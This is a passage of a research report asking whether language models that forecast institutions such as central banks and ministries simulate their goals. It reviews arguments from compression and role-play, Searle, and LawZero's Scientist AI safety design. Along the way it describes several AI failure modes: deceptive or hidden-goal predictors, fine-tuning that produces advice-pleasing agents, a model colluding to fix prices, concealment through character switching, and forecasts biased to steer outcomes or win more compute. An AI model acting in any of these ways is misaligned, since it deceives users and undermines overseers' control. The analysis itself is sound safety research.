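Functionalists can accept that condition. To meet it, a predictor simulating the Fed would need one state that represents the inflation the committee expects and another that represents the inflation it wants, and the two would have to combine to produce the decision roughly as they do in the real committee. A predictor that carries out simulated goal pursuit comes close to meeting the condition, but one that forecasts "hold" because of a phrase in last week's speeches does not. The functionalist argument doesn't establish which kind of predictor training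 will produce, so it relies on the computational argument for that.

### The argument from compression

Marks and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. If a document asks "What is 347 × 28?" and begins a worked solution, a model can continue it correctly only if it has learned to multiply. There are 81,000 ways to pair a three-digit number with a two-digit one, so learning the method is much easier than memorizing the answers. They make a similar claim about a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. They say that continuing the story requires modelling the beliefs, intentions and desires of both characters.

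Suppose that a central bank's decision depends on twenty yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether oil prices have jumped, whether a large bank is in trouble and whether the government has just cut taxes. These circumstances can combine in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. A predictor could try to memorise the bank's decision for each combination.

The main difficulty with the complete table is that nobody could fill it in. At eight meetings a year, the bank would need 131,072 years to encounter every combination once. Thirty years of records cover at most 240 combinations, or 0.02 percent of them, and a predictor that had only memorised those could not predict the decisions for the rest. Storage is a smaller problem. With three possible decisions, the table needs about 1.7 million bits, or roughly 200 kilobytes, which is far less than a large language model takes up. With forty circumstances, however,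 there are over a trillion combinations, and storage becomes a serious problem too.

A goal and a planner cover every case in very little space. Let π and u be the inflation and unemployment that the bank expects if it leaves interest rates alone. Each circumstance moves both by some fixed amount, which takes 40 numbers, plus two starting values. A rate rise lowers inflation by e and raises unemployment by f, and a cut does the opposite. The bank wants inflation to be π* and unemployment to be u*, and λ is the weight it gives to unemployment relative to inflation. If a is −1 for a cut, 0 for a hold and 1 for a rise, the planner calculates how far each option would leave the bank from its goals,

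L(a) = (π − e·a − π*)² + λ(u + f·a − u*)²,

and predicts the option with the smallest L.

This planner has 47 numbers. At 16 bits each they take 752 bits, about 2,200 times less than the table, and the instructions for adding and comparing are short. The 240 recorded meetings might also be enough to estimate 47 numbers, but they fill almost none of the table. A model that has to predict a lot of text with limited capacity would benefit greatly from finding something like this planner.

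Hubinger and colleagues rely on a similar idea. They list nine things a language model might be internally, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world and a deceptive agent. They discard the rules of thumb, at least for models good enough to handle other cognitive tasks at a human level, because predicting agents like humans "should require some degree of optimization". They give no proof or experimental evidence for this step. They have humans in mind, but the step seems at least as plausible for governments and companies, which pay whole departments to look for better options.

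### Shortcuts and stored plans

Unfortunately for the argument, the planner is not the most compact way to cover the million cases. If we multiply out the formula, we get

L(a) = constant − 2a·s + a²·k,

where s = e(π − π*) − λf(u − u*) and k = e² + λf². Raising rates is therefore best when s is above k/2, cutting is best when s is below −k/2, and holding is best in between. Since s is just a weighted sum of the twenty circumstances plus a constant, a predictor needs only twenty weights, the constant and a threshold. With 22 numbers instead of 47, it gives the same answer as the planner in all 1,048,576 cases, and it never considers what a rise would achieve. The Taylor rule, which economists use to describe central banks, is a formula of this general kind. If training favours whatever is most compact, it should favour the rule over the planner here.

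The planner does better when the bank's situation changes in a way the rule does not account for. If higher interest rates started to push inflation up, the planner would need to change only the sign of e, while the rule would need new values for nearly all of its weights. A language model also has to predict hundreds of institutions with different goals, and learning a separate set of weights for each would be wasteful.

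But a predictor could take a shortcut here too. The formula for s contains the bank's goals explicitly, as π*, u* and λ, so a predictor that had learned it could read an institution's goals from the context, insert them and get the right forecast without comparing any options. Variety among institutions is therefore a good reason to expect a predictor to represent goals, but a weaker reason to expect it to simulate pursuing them.

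The formula exists because the example is so simple. If the bank plans its next ten meetings together, it has 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences of decisions. If two companies are fighting over a takeover, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A formula sometimes solves such problems too, but often no method much shorter than a search gives the right answer. The computational argument is most convincing in these cases. But the predictor needs the answer the institution will actually reach, and an institution that can't search through 59,049 sequences will use its own shortcuts.

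A predictor could also store the results of planning. AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, plays well without looking ahead because it has learned from many games. For institutions, much of the planning is already in the training text. Ministries publish contingency plans, and analysts write about what the Fed would do if oil prices doubled. A model trained on enough of this text can repeat the conclusions, or adapt them to cases that fall between the ones covered, without redoing the planning, because people have already done the thinking, as they have for Block's machine. The stored conclusions become less useful as circumstances differ more from those people wrote about in advance.

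Training also may not find the most compact solution. A planner can be described compactly but takes many steps to run, and a language model has only a fixed number of steps for each token. The order in which a model learns may matter too. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between training that tends towards the simplest solution regardless of where it starts and training where early learning affects the result. They use the distinction to ask whether models will become deceptive, but it applies equally well to planners and rules. A model that first learned rules of thumb for routine Fed meetings might keep adding exceptions and never replace the rules with a planner.

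The argument from compression shows that a good predictor of institutions must have learned something more general than a list of cases. It also suggests that the predictor is likely to simulate the pursuit of goals when the circumstances are new, the institution plans several steps ahead and no one has published the answer. For an ordinary interest-rate decision, the argument gives little reason to expect more than a formula that includes the Fed's goals.

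### Whose goal the planner serves

Even if both arguments succeed, and a predictor contains a planner organised just like the Fed, that planner compares the Fed's options, and its result goes into a forecast of the Fed. The argument from compression gives no reason to think that the predictor compares its own possible answers by their effects, since doing so would not help it predict documents that already exist. The functionalist argument gives no such reason either, and shows at most that the predictor contains an agent with the Fed's aims. The predictor itself need not share those aims, just as a chess player can work out an opponent's best move without wanting the opponent to win.

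Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction. People plan far ahead, so a model that predicts them well should have the machinery for long-term optimisation, but it may use that machinery only for prediction. They also think that training for prediction is less likely than most other training to produce a deceptive agent. Once a model understands the world, "predict the next token" is a very simple goal to add, so having a hidden goal instead would save little or no space. Training for prediction also gives a model only a slight incentive to learn about its own situation, which it would have to understand to deceive anyone.

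Hubinger and colleagues are less confident about what happens afterwards, when many developers fine-tune their models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which strengthens whatever outputs people rate highly. They describe how this could turn a predictor into an agent. At first, the training might produce a prediction of some very helpful character. Further training might then remove everything about the character except its core process of optimisation, until that process was choosing the model's own outputs. They consider it plausible but uncertain that fine-tuned models remain predictors. As possible safeguards, they suggest mixing ordinary prediction into the fine-tuning or penalising the model for moving too far from its original probabilities.

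The same could happen with a simulated institution, although they don't discuss it. A finance ministry might fine-tune a forecaster on how satisfied ministers were with its advice. The forecaster might begin by predicting what a capable treasury would recommend, then come to use the simulated treasury's planning machinery to choose whatever advice would please ministers most. The fine-tuning would then have given the forecaster a goal of its own, while the earlier simulation would only have supplied the machinery for pursuing it.

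Hubinger and colleagues mention another possibility that doesn't require fine-tuning. A powerful predictor might search internally for a program to help with a difficult prediction, then find and run one with harmful aims. A pure predictor would have no reason to avoid this, unlike an AI that cared about the consequences.

In one example from Hubinger and colleagues, someone runs a company by having a model simulate an interview with a successful chief executive, such as Bill Gates, and following the advice. The simulated Gates might realise that his answers were running a company and conclude that he was in a simulation. They say it isn't clear how he would react. If he began to give answers designed to change the real world, and the real Gates would have done the same in his place, the prediction would be accurate and the predictor would have no goal of its own. But the company would still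 be following the advice of a simulated person who was trying to change the real world.

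## The view that the model only plays a part

A sceptic would say that nobody inside the model is trying to change the world. The model plays the simulated Gates much as an actor can play Hamlet without wanting revenge. By the same reasoning, a model that speaks for a finance ministry is playing a role, and nothing in it pursues the ministry's interests.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models*, by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), sets out this view for chatbots. They wanted people to use everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" without mistaking chatbots for humans. Their examples, like those of most people who take this view, are persons, so the applications to ministries below are this report's own.

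### A part without a player

To turn a language model into a chatbot, a developer places a hidden description of a character, usually with some sample dialogue, before the user's first message. The model continues the document, and the most plausible continuation is what someone fitting the description would say. The user's messages become part of the same document, so they can add to the description or override it. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023 and claimed to love others. Rejected lovers and rogue computers are stock characters in the training text, and the conversations had cued the model to play them.

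A language model is more like an improviser who hasn't settled on a character than an actor in a scripted play who has studied one in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot never chooses one and only makes each answer fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then has the chatbot regenerate its reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. Shanahan and colleagues say the model maintains a "superposition" of possible characters, meaning a probability distribution that narrows as the conversation goes on.

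The same test would work on a simulated trade ministry. Real ministries often enter negotiations with a secret limit, such as the lowest tariff on imported steel they will accept. Suppose a user bargains with the simulated ministry, then asks for its limit and regenerates the reply ten times. If the answers range from 4 to 12 percent, no fixed limit guided the earlier offers, even if the ministry sounded firm. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Many current models write out reasoning that users don't see, so a simulated ministry could set a limit there and keep to it.

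The account also covers lying. A chatbot may say something false because it is making things up, repeating an outdated fact, or playing a character who deceives. Regenerating the reply helps tell the first two apart, because invented answers vary widely and outdated ones stay much the same. A deceptive character's answers may also be stable, but they change with the listener. For example, a simulated finance ministry might tell bondholders that its debt is under control and tell a lender of last resort that it is not. For Shanahan and colleagues, this pattern would show which character the model is playing, but the model itself would have no intention to deceive.

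Shanahan and colleagues also say that the simulator has no agency, "not even in a degraded sense", and no goals of its own. On this view, a model's role-play differs from a person's. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen. The other player can predict what the Queen will do only by considering what the Queen believes and wants, so by interpretivist standards the Queen has many of the marks of a mind. Roberta has separate aims, such as keeping up the pretence and having a good time. Shanahan and colleagues accept that a model can play the Queen but deny that it contains anyone like Roberta.

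They take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally, so on their account a model could play a central bank and still simulate the pursuit of goals to work out the bank's next line. They also limit their claims to models that have had no post-training, although almost everyone now uses fine-tuned models. They say it is unclear how well the account holds up after fine-tuning, which might begin to break down the distinction between simulator and character.

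A simulated institution can still cause harm, even if the model is only playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone whom a chatbot tricked into sending money to a real bank account would take little comfort from learning that it was only playing a role. A ministry would be in the same position if it let a model playing its debt office trade real bonds and lost money.

### Whether the model believes its lines

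If a model only plays a part, what it treats as true should stay largely the same. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this on ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five general types from past eras. They collected false statements that each character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an aether. They used a probe, a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. On its scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

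Researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice. The model then identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, but the degree to which it represented the character's false beliefs as true rose by only 0.05 on the probe's scale. When a questioner asked whether it was sure, it stood by those beliefs 14 percent of the time, and it often backed down while staying in character. Prompting alone also changed what the model said far more than what it represented as true.

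Deeper training had a larger effect. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained the model on a written account of each character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself, the false beliefs rose by 0.12, and the model defended them 62 percent of the time. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model broadly malicious, raised falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

This result supports the role-play view for lightly prompted models. However, the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, and the experiment concerned beliefs, not aims. A model that a user has only told to speak for a finance ministry can probably generate the claim that the ministry's debt is sustainable while still representing that claim as false. We should be less confident of this if the ministry had trained the model thoroughly in the ministry's outlook.

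### Simulated rain and simulated arithmetic

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives an older philosophical reason to doubt that a simulated ministry wants anything. Searle imagined being locked in a room with an English rulebook for answering one string of Chinese symbols with another. His answers seem to people outside as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. A simulated fire does not burn down the neighbourhood, so he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. On this argument, a simulated central bank does not want low inflation.

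The usual reply is that thinking is more like arithmetic than like rain. A computer that simulates someone adding 2 and 2 gets 4, and it is hard to say what real addition has that this lacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that people who accept Searle's conclusion may have to call this only "as-if" calculation. In Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), a philosophy student mocks this idea by arguing that if a cash register can't calculate because it only spins its gears, then people can't calculate either, because they only fire neurons.

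Searle anticipated the reply and thought it relied on two meanings of "information processing". If the phrase implies that the symbols mean something to whoever processes them, computers don't do it, because a computer that prints "4" doesn't know that it means four. If the phrase doesn't imply this, then stomachs and hurricanes process information too, and the similarity between computers and minds has little significance. He did grant that his desk adding machine could calculate, but he denied that its states were about anything.

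David Chalmers proposed that a simulation of a thing is also an instance of it if being that kind of thing depends only on how the parts are organised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes this principle and raises the question of whether an artificial heart is a simulated heart or just a heart made of different material. It also reports that philosophers still disagree about whether Searle's argument is sound.

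Chalmers's principle has different implications for different parts of a central bank's work. A simulated rise in interest rates costs borrowers nothing, just as simulated rain makes nothing wet. But simulated goal pursuit is a calculation, so a predictor that simulates the bank comparing its options actually compares them. Searle could accept this and still deny that the predictor wants what the bank wants.

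That denial does little to address the worry about steering. Searle allows that a program could match a native speaker's answers without understanding the language, and presumably another program could match a ministry's plans without understanding them.

If Searle is right about the Chinese room, it also becomes harder to credit a real ministry with beliefs over and above those of its staff. Some critics replied to Searle that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, even if the person doesn't. He found it absurd that adding bits of paper to a person could produce understanding that the person lacked. The same objection would apply to a ministry, since it is largely people and paper.

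### Where the agency might be

Marks and colleagues ask which part of an AI system any agency belongs to. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about preferred outcomes. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise profit while running a simulated business, and it colluded with other sellers to fix prices. They ask whether behaviour like this comes from the Assistant character or from something outside it. They describe several possible answers without choosing one, and they don't apply any of them to simulated institutions.

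On the operating-system view, all the agency belongs to the simulated characters. On the strict version of this view, the model is still purely a predictor after post-training. A looser version allows small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, provided they don't amount to a new agent.

This view supports only half of the sceptic's position. The engine has no goals, as Shanahan and colleagues also hold, but the character's goals are real enough to explain and predict what the system does. If that is also true of a simulated ministry, something in the system pursues the ministry's interests. A neutral engine could then accurately simulate a ministry that was trying to mislead its readers.

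The opposite extreme is the view that the model is itself an agent playing a part, the "shoggoth" mentioned earlier. Marks and colleagues compare it to an actor playing Hamlet who has him call for higher pay for actors. The model might likewise have a simulated ministry recommend whatever served the model's own goals, such as buying more computers. Even someone who understood the real ministry perfectly would fail to predict this advice.

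The agent playing the part could also be another simulated character, and in a chatbot the obvious candidate is the Assistant. Marks and colleagues distinguish faithful actors, who set their own aims aside while performing, from unfaithful ones, who let those aims distort the part. If a user asks for a belligerent government's reply to an ultimatum, an Assistant that dislikes violence might soften the threats. The forecast would then be too peaceful because of the Assistant's aims, not the government's.

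The router view falls between these extremes. On this view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character speaks. For example, if a company trains a model to keep users engaged, the model might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention, even though no character has that aim. Such a router is crude compared with the characters, may fail in situations unlike those in training, and can act only through a character.

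In another example, a developer trains a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It could learn to have Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching to Bob would mislead the user even though neither character lied.

Real ministries do much the same when they send out a press officer who hasn't been told about the budget shortfall. This makes the router view harder to apply to institutions than to people, because deciding who speaks is part of how a ministry works. A model that switches from the chief economist to the uninformed press officer may be predicting the ministry accurately. But if it switches because its developer rewarded concealment, and would switch even when the real ministry would have sent the economist,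 the mechanism that chooses the speaker has something like a limited goal. A reader might not be able to tell these cases apart from a single transcript.

Finally, the direction of a story can shape events that no character intends. Marks and colleagues call this narrative agency, though they are unsure whether it is really agency. They compare it to *Breaking Bad*, a television series whose main character becomes corrupt without having planned to. A simulated border dispute could escalate in the same way. Novelists and historians write more about crises that led to war than about those officials quietly settled, so a model might continue the story towards war even if both simulated governments would rather compromise. An experimenter could test for this by keeping the governments' aims fixed and changing the prompt from the opening of a thriller to a diplomatic cable. If war became much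 less likely, the genre was probably responsible.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most of the agency to lie in the characters. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities the model already has, and a model that can simulate many goal-directed characters can meet the demands of post-training by adapting one of them. They compare this to how evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But networks that started with random weights have learned to play chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so agency can also arise without a character to build on. Marks and colleagues suggest that new agency might be more likely if developers trained models for work unlike anything a person does, such as running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. Running an entire company or ministry could be such work, since no single person in the training text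 does it.

The evidence so far is mixed. When Marks and colleagues left out the usual chat formatting when they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. An agent with steady aims of its own would be less likely to do that. But fine-tuning also affects predictions outside the Assistant's lines. For example, one fine-tuned model predicted that coin flips would come out the way the Assistant would prefer. The operating-system view looks like a good approximation for today's models, but the strict version is probably wrong.

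### Three readings of one prompt

Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant much as one would about a person. This is harder with a ministry, which has no single psychology. Its economists may disagree with its minister, and its press office discloses less than either of them knows. When a user tells a model to play an institution, the model has to predict which of its members is speaking.

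Suppose a user writes "You are the government of X", says the country's foreign reserves will run out in six weeks, and asks whether the government will devalue its currency this month. The model could interpret the prompt in at least three ways.

The model could continue as a spokesperson, saying that the government remains fully committed to the present exchange rate. A government that plans to devalue has good reason to deny it until the last minute, because people who expect a devaluation sell the currency at once. The model can therefore write the statement from the official line without predicting what the government will do.

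The model could instead continue the text as an author writing about the government. The reply might begin with ministers arriving at a side entrance on a Friday evening, and it would probably end in a devaluation, because a crisis that comes to nothing makes a poor story.

The model could also continue the text as the government itself, by writing a cabinet paper. The paper would compare devaluing by 15 percent, borrowing abroad and restricting withdrawals, and might recommend devaluing after the markets close on Friday and denying the plan until then. Simulating the government's pursuit of its goals would help the model's predictions most in this case.

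If the model is unsure which reading is right, its reply comes from a mixture of them:

P(reply | prompt) = Σ_r P(r | prompt) · P(reply | r, prompt),

where r runs over the three readings. The numbers below are invented.

| Reading | Probability at the start | Chance of saying the currency will be devalued | Chance of first calling the exchange rate safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spokesperson | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
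| Author | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Government itself | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

If the user asks about devaluation straight away, 35 percent of the model's replies predict a devaluation. If the user first asks whether the exchange rate is safe, and the model happens to answer that it is, the probability of the spokesperson reading rises from 50 to 90 percent by Bayes' rule. If the chances in the third column stay the same, only 9 percent of replies to the next question will predict a devaluation. The share falls because the model is now more likely to play the spokesperson, not because it has new information about the reserves. Neither 35 nor 9 percent is the model's estimate of the chance that X will devalue.

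Fine-tuned chatbots complicate this further because the Assistant character may still be the one playing the part. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Google's Gemma 2 27B was told to act as a judge and introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI designed to emulate a judge. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activity away from the Assistant character, it called itself the gavel and the scale of justice, and finally "Judgement". It went from speaking as an AI playing an official to speaking as something like the institution itself, and never spoke as an ordinary human judge. Similarly, a chatbot told to be the government of X might answer as an AI adviser and openly discuss the case for devaluation, whereas a government spokesperson would deny there was one.

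## The view that goals can be inferred without being held

A system that only assigned probabilities to statements, such as "X will devalue this month", could forecast whether the government of X will devalue its currency without speaking for that government. It would still have to infer what the government wants, but it could treat that as one more unknown fact, much as a historian infers a dead king's motives without sharing them.

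Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio's Montreal nonprofit LawZero is developing, would be such a system. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, claims that the scientific modelling of agents "does not require the modeler themselves to be an agent". Bengio and colleagues later gave a mathematical argument for the design's safety. They have mostly people and AI systems in mind, and don't themselves extend the design to a finance ministry.

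### What LawZero means by agency

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that agency has three ingredients, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system. For example, kitchen scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others when all else is equal. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason efficiently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* used the same definition earlier.

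A central bank scores high on intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. LawZero wants Scientist AI to have high intelligence but few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

The standard for goal-directedness is strict. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier trained in the usual way has no goal, but one whose training gives double weight to one class has a preference. Suppose programmers train a forecaster on past currency crises and count errors on cases that ended in devaluation twice as heavily as errors on the others. Where the evidence supports a 30 percent chance of devaluation, this forecaster will learn to report 46 percent. By LawZero's definition it is slightly goal-directed, even though it doesn't choose its answers for their effects on anyone.

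### Contextualization

People write with purposes, and much of what they write is false. Fornasiere and colleagues think that a predictor trained directly on such text learns how the writers pursue their goals, along with facts about the world. LawZero's remedy, contextualization, is to rewrite the training text so that it records who made each claim.

Suppose a finance ministry writes on its website, "Inflation is under control." The rewritten version would be "The finance ministry stated on 3 March that inflation is under control," which would be true even if prices were doubling every month. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give a similar example, in which a company's statement that its product is safe counts only as evidence that the company said so.

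Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. It lists the speaker, place and date. They reserve a different, factual wording for direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. Developers can later use the factual wording to ask whether inflation is under control, rather than what a ministry would say about it.

During training, a component called the Explainer generates unobserved statements that might account for each record, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among the possible explanations, but it may also add others, such as "the ministry wants to calm investors before it sells bonds". Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can observe an intention directly, so the Predictor can only estimate its probability.

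The table works through the ministry's statement with invented numbers. Before the statement, the Predictor considers all four combinations equally likely.

| Inflation under control? | Ministry wants to calm investors? | Chance that it makes the statement | Probability after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 0.375 |
| Yes | No | 0.60 | 0.250 |
| No | Yes | 0.80 | 0.333 |
| No | No | 0.10 | 0.042 |

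The statement raises the Predictor's probability that inflation is under control from 50 to 62.5 percent, and its probability that the ministry wants to calm investors from 50 to 71 percent. Suppose that an independent survey of shop prices then gives a result that is four times as likely if inflation is out of control as if it is under control. The Predictor's probability that inflation is under control falls to 29 percent, while its probability that the ministry wants to calm investors rises to 80 percent.

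Here the ministry's aim is only a represented goal. But to fill in the third column, the Predictor must estimate how often a worried ministry would make a false claim. It could rely on past cases, or it could work out what the ministry would gain by lying. The second method is simulated goal pursuit. Contextualization doesn't rule it out, and Bengio and colleagues don't try to.

### Documents with many authors

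Bengio and colleagues define a communication act as something that "a named agent" uttered. An institution evidently counts as one, because one of their examples is a statement from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ. They don't discuss what happens when the named speaker is a group of people who disagree.

Suppose economists draft the ministry's statement, the minister's office adds the sentence about inflation, and the central bank removes a warning about wages. The record still has one speaker, the ministry. Perhaps only the minister wanted to calm investors, while the economists wanted the inflation sentence taken out. The deleted warning leaves no trace, because contextualization records only what someone said.

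A further problem is that if a committee caught in the discursive dilemma published all its judgments, the Predictor could explain them only by the voting rule, not by the beliefs and aims of a single speaker.

The design allows the Explainer to propose that the minister overruled the economists, or that the committee voted on each claim separately. Minutes, leaked drafts and memoirs would help it do this. But the only explanation it must consider is that the claim is true. If an institution publishes little about its internal disputes, the Predictor may attribute its claims to a single motive that none of the authors quite had. List would mind this less than Moen would, since List thinks an institution can have aims of its own.

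### A target with no audience

The next part of the design is what the Predictor learns to approximate. Bengio and colleagues start with a prior, P_0, which gives some probability to every possible causal account of the world and favours shorter ones. Updating it on the dataset D_n of contextualized records gives the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

which is the probability of statement y given context x and all the records. Developers then train a network, Q, with an objective that reaches zero only when Q gives the same answer as P_n to every question.

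In the ministry example, 29 percent is the right answer after the survey, even if the ministry or its investors would prefer a different number. Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest because only the prior and the data determine it, though it can still be wrong if the data are poor. An ordinary language model, asked to continue "Inflation is", would instead estimate what a writer would probably put next.

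No computer could work out P_n exactly, so Q has to approximate it. For harder questions, the Explainer generates several sets of possible explanations, Q evaluates each one, and the system averages the results. Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer a generator and Q an estimator, and say that only the estimator needs to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them fairly.

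If Scientist AI simulates a ministry anywhere, it seems most likely to do so in the generator, since a good way to explain a ministry's statement is to reconstruct the case its officials would have made. The estimator would then have to judge arguments written from the ministry's point of view. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the related danger that a clever enough system for proposing actions can find the inputs on which a weaker checker gives wrong answers. Part of his solution is for the checker to estimate how reliable its own answer is, and to reject questions where the answer isn't reliable enough.

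### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate target doesn't help much if training also rewards something else. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariance, which means no update to the Predictor may depend on the effects its answers have once released. For example, a finance ministry choosing between two equally accurate versions of a forecaster could not pick the one whose published forecasts had done more to calm investors.

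The rule also bars developers from choosing a version by its accuracy after release, because a forecaster can improve its record by making the world easier to predict. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) warned that a predictor rewarded for such accuracy would have an incentive to bias its answers so that engineers gave it more computing power. Developers may still train the Predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but they may not reward it for bringing those consequences about.

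Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal version with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast puts the chance of a rise anywhere from 25 to 75 percent, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor with the goal of getting the number to 10 could forecast a 75 percent chance of a rise whenever the number was below 10, and a 25 percent chance whenever it was above. It would then control the number while making only accurate forecasts.

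Consequence-invariance excludes this policy. In this small world, up and down are mirror images and neither the prior nor the past favours either, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat −5 as the mirror image of 5. If it announces a 75 percent chance of a rise at 5, it must announce a 25 percent chance of one at −5, which pushes the number away from 10.

But a predictor that always pulls the number back to 0 passes, because that goal stays the same when mirrored. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. For the same reason, a forecaster that kept nudging an exchange rate back to its starting level could pass if the market were equally symmetrical, and central banks often have that goal. Bengio and colleagues also say that outsiders would find it hard to verify consequence-invariance from a system's answers alone.

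### The guardrail

Someone still has to consider the consequences before the system releases an answer. LawZero gives this job to separate code that people can inspect. Developers specify a harmful event, H, and the code asks the Predictor how much an answer would raise the risk of H compared with saying nothing:

Δ = logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | no answer),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) and negative differences count as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer.

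Suppose a user asks whether the country's largest bank will fail this week, and H is a run on the banks. The Predictor estimates a 1 percent chance of a run if the system stays silent and 2 percent if it answers. Δ is then 0.70, so with α set at 0.5 the user gets no answer.

Small risks can add up. With the same threshold, the system would release twenty answers that each added 0.1, even though together they could raise a 1 percent risk to about 7 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that developers must check the total risk separately.

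The guardrail also relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a bias towards the finance ministry could let through exactly the answers that served the ministry. Most of the formal argument is about how likely training is to produce a Predictor with dangerous errors of this kind.

### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers that pass the guardrail raise the log-odds of H, calculated using P_n, by more than a chosen limit compared with constant silence. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that the predictors in each band are about equally far from P_n overall.

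R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among networks whose internal numbers are random, as they are before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. At every step of training,

P(predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The result holds because the share of dangerous predictors in each band after training is at most C_bad times R_shell, and an average over the bands can't exceed the largest value in any band.

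Suppose one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training makes dangerous predictors up to a thousand times more common. The chance of ending up with one is then at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio compares making all of them to winning a game of Go by chance. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs a hundred such moves, random play succeeds with probability 10^−200. Bengio and colleagues make a similar estimate for a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. For 100 users to be seriously harmed, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors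 are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20000.

An appendix uses geometry to derive a similar rarity. It treats a predictor's errors as a random direction in a space with one dimension for each way of being wrong. If 10 of 1,000 dimensions matter for the harm, its formula gives a probability below 10^−350 that at least half of the squared error falls in those 10.

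These tiny numbers depend on errors having separate causes. Suppose instead that one predictor in a hundred has a general tendency to believe finance ministries, and that this tendency alone produces all 10,000 errors. R_shell is then at least 0.01, and the bound becomes useless if C_bad is 100 or more. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions where networks can vary a lot with little change in loss.

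A simulated institution could be a common cause of this kind, since one represented goal affects many predictions. A predictor that relied too heavily on the ministry would lose accuracy wherever the records showed the ministry to be wrong, so training would tend to reduce the bias there. The more worrying bias would appear only on questions with little evidence.

Another reason for caution about R_shell is that the bound requires dangerous predictors to be rare even among the very few random networks that happen to forecast well, not just among random networks in general. A typical random network could hardly pursue a ministry's aims or forecast inflation, but those that forecast well presumably contain some machinery for modelling what ministries want. Bengio and colleagues recognise that they need the stronger claim and support it with informal arguments.

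Nobody can yet calculate either factor. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors, which could show that R_shell is large but couldn't prove that it is small. The bound also gives little protection against harms that take only one or two errors, such as a single false forecast that starts a bank run. Because P_n is the standard for judging danger, a hazard that the data don't reveal goes uncounted. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or larger agents that contain the Predictor.

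A weaker result does not require C_bad to be small. With enough computing power, the trained predictor Q approaches P_n, so if P_n is safe behind the guardrail, Q eventually will be too. This result does not cover a predictor that developers release before training has brought it close enough to P_n.

### A target that contains malicious agents

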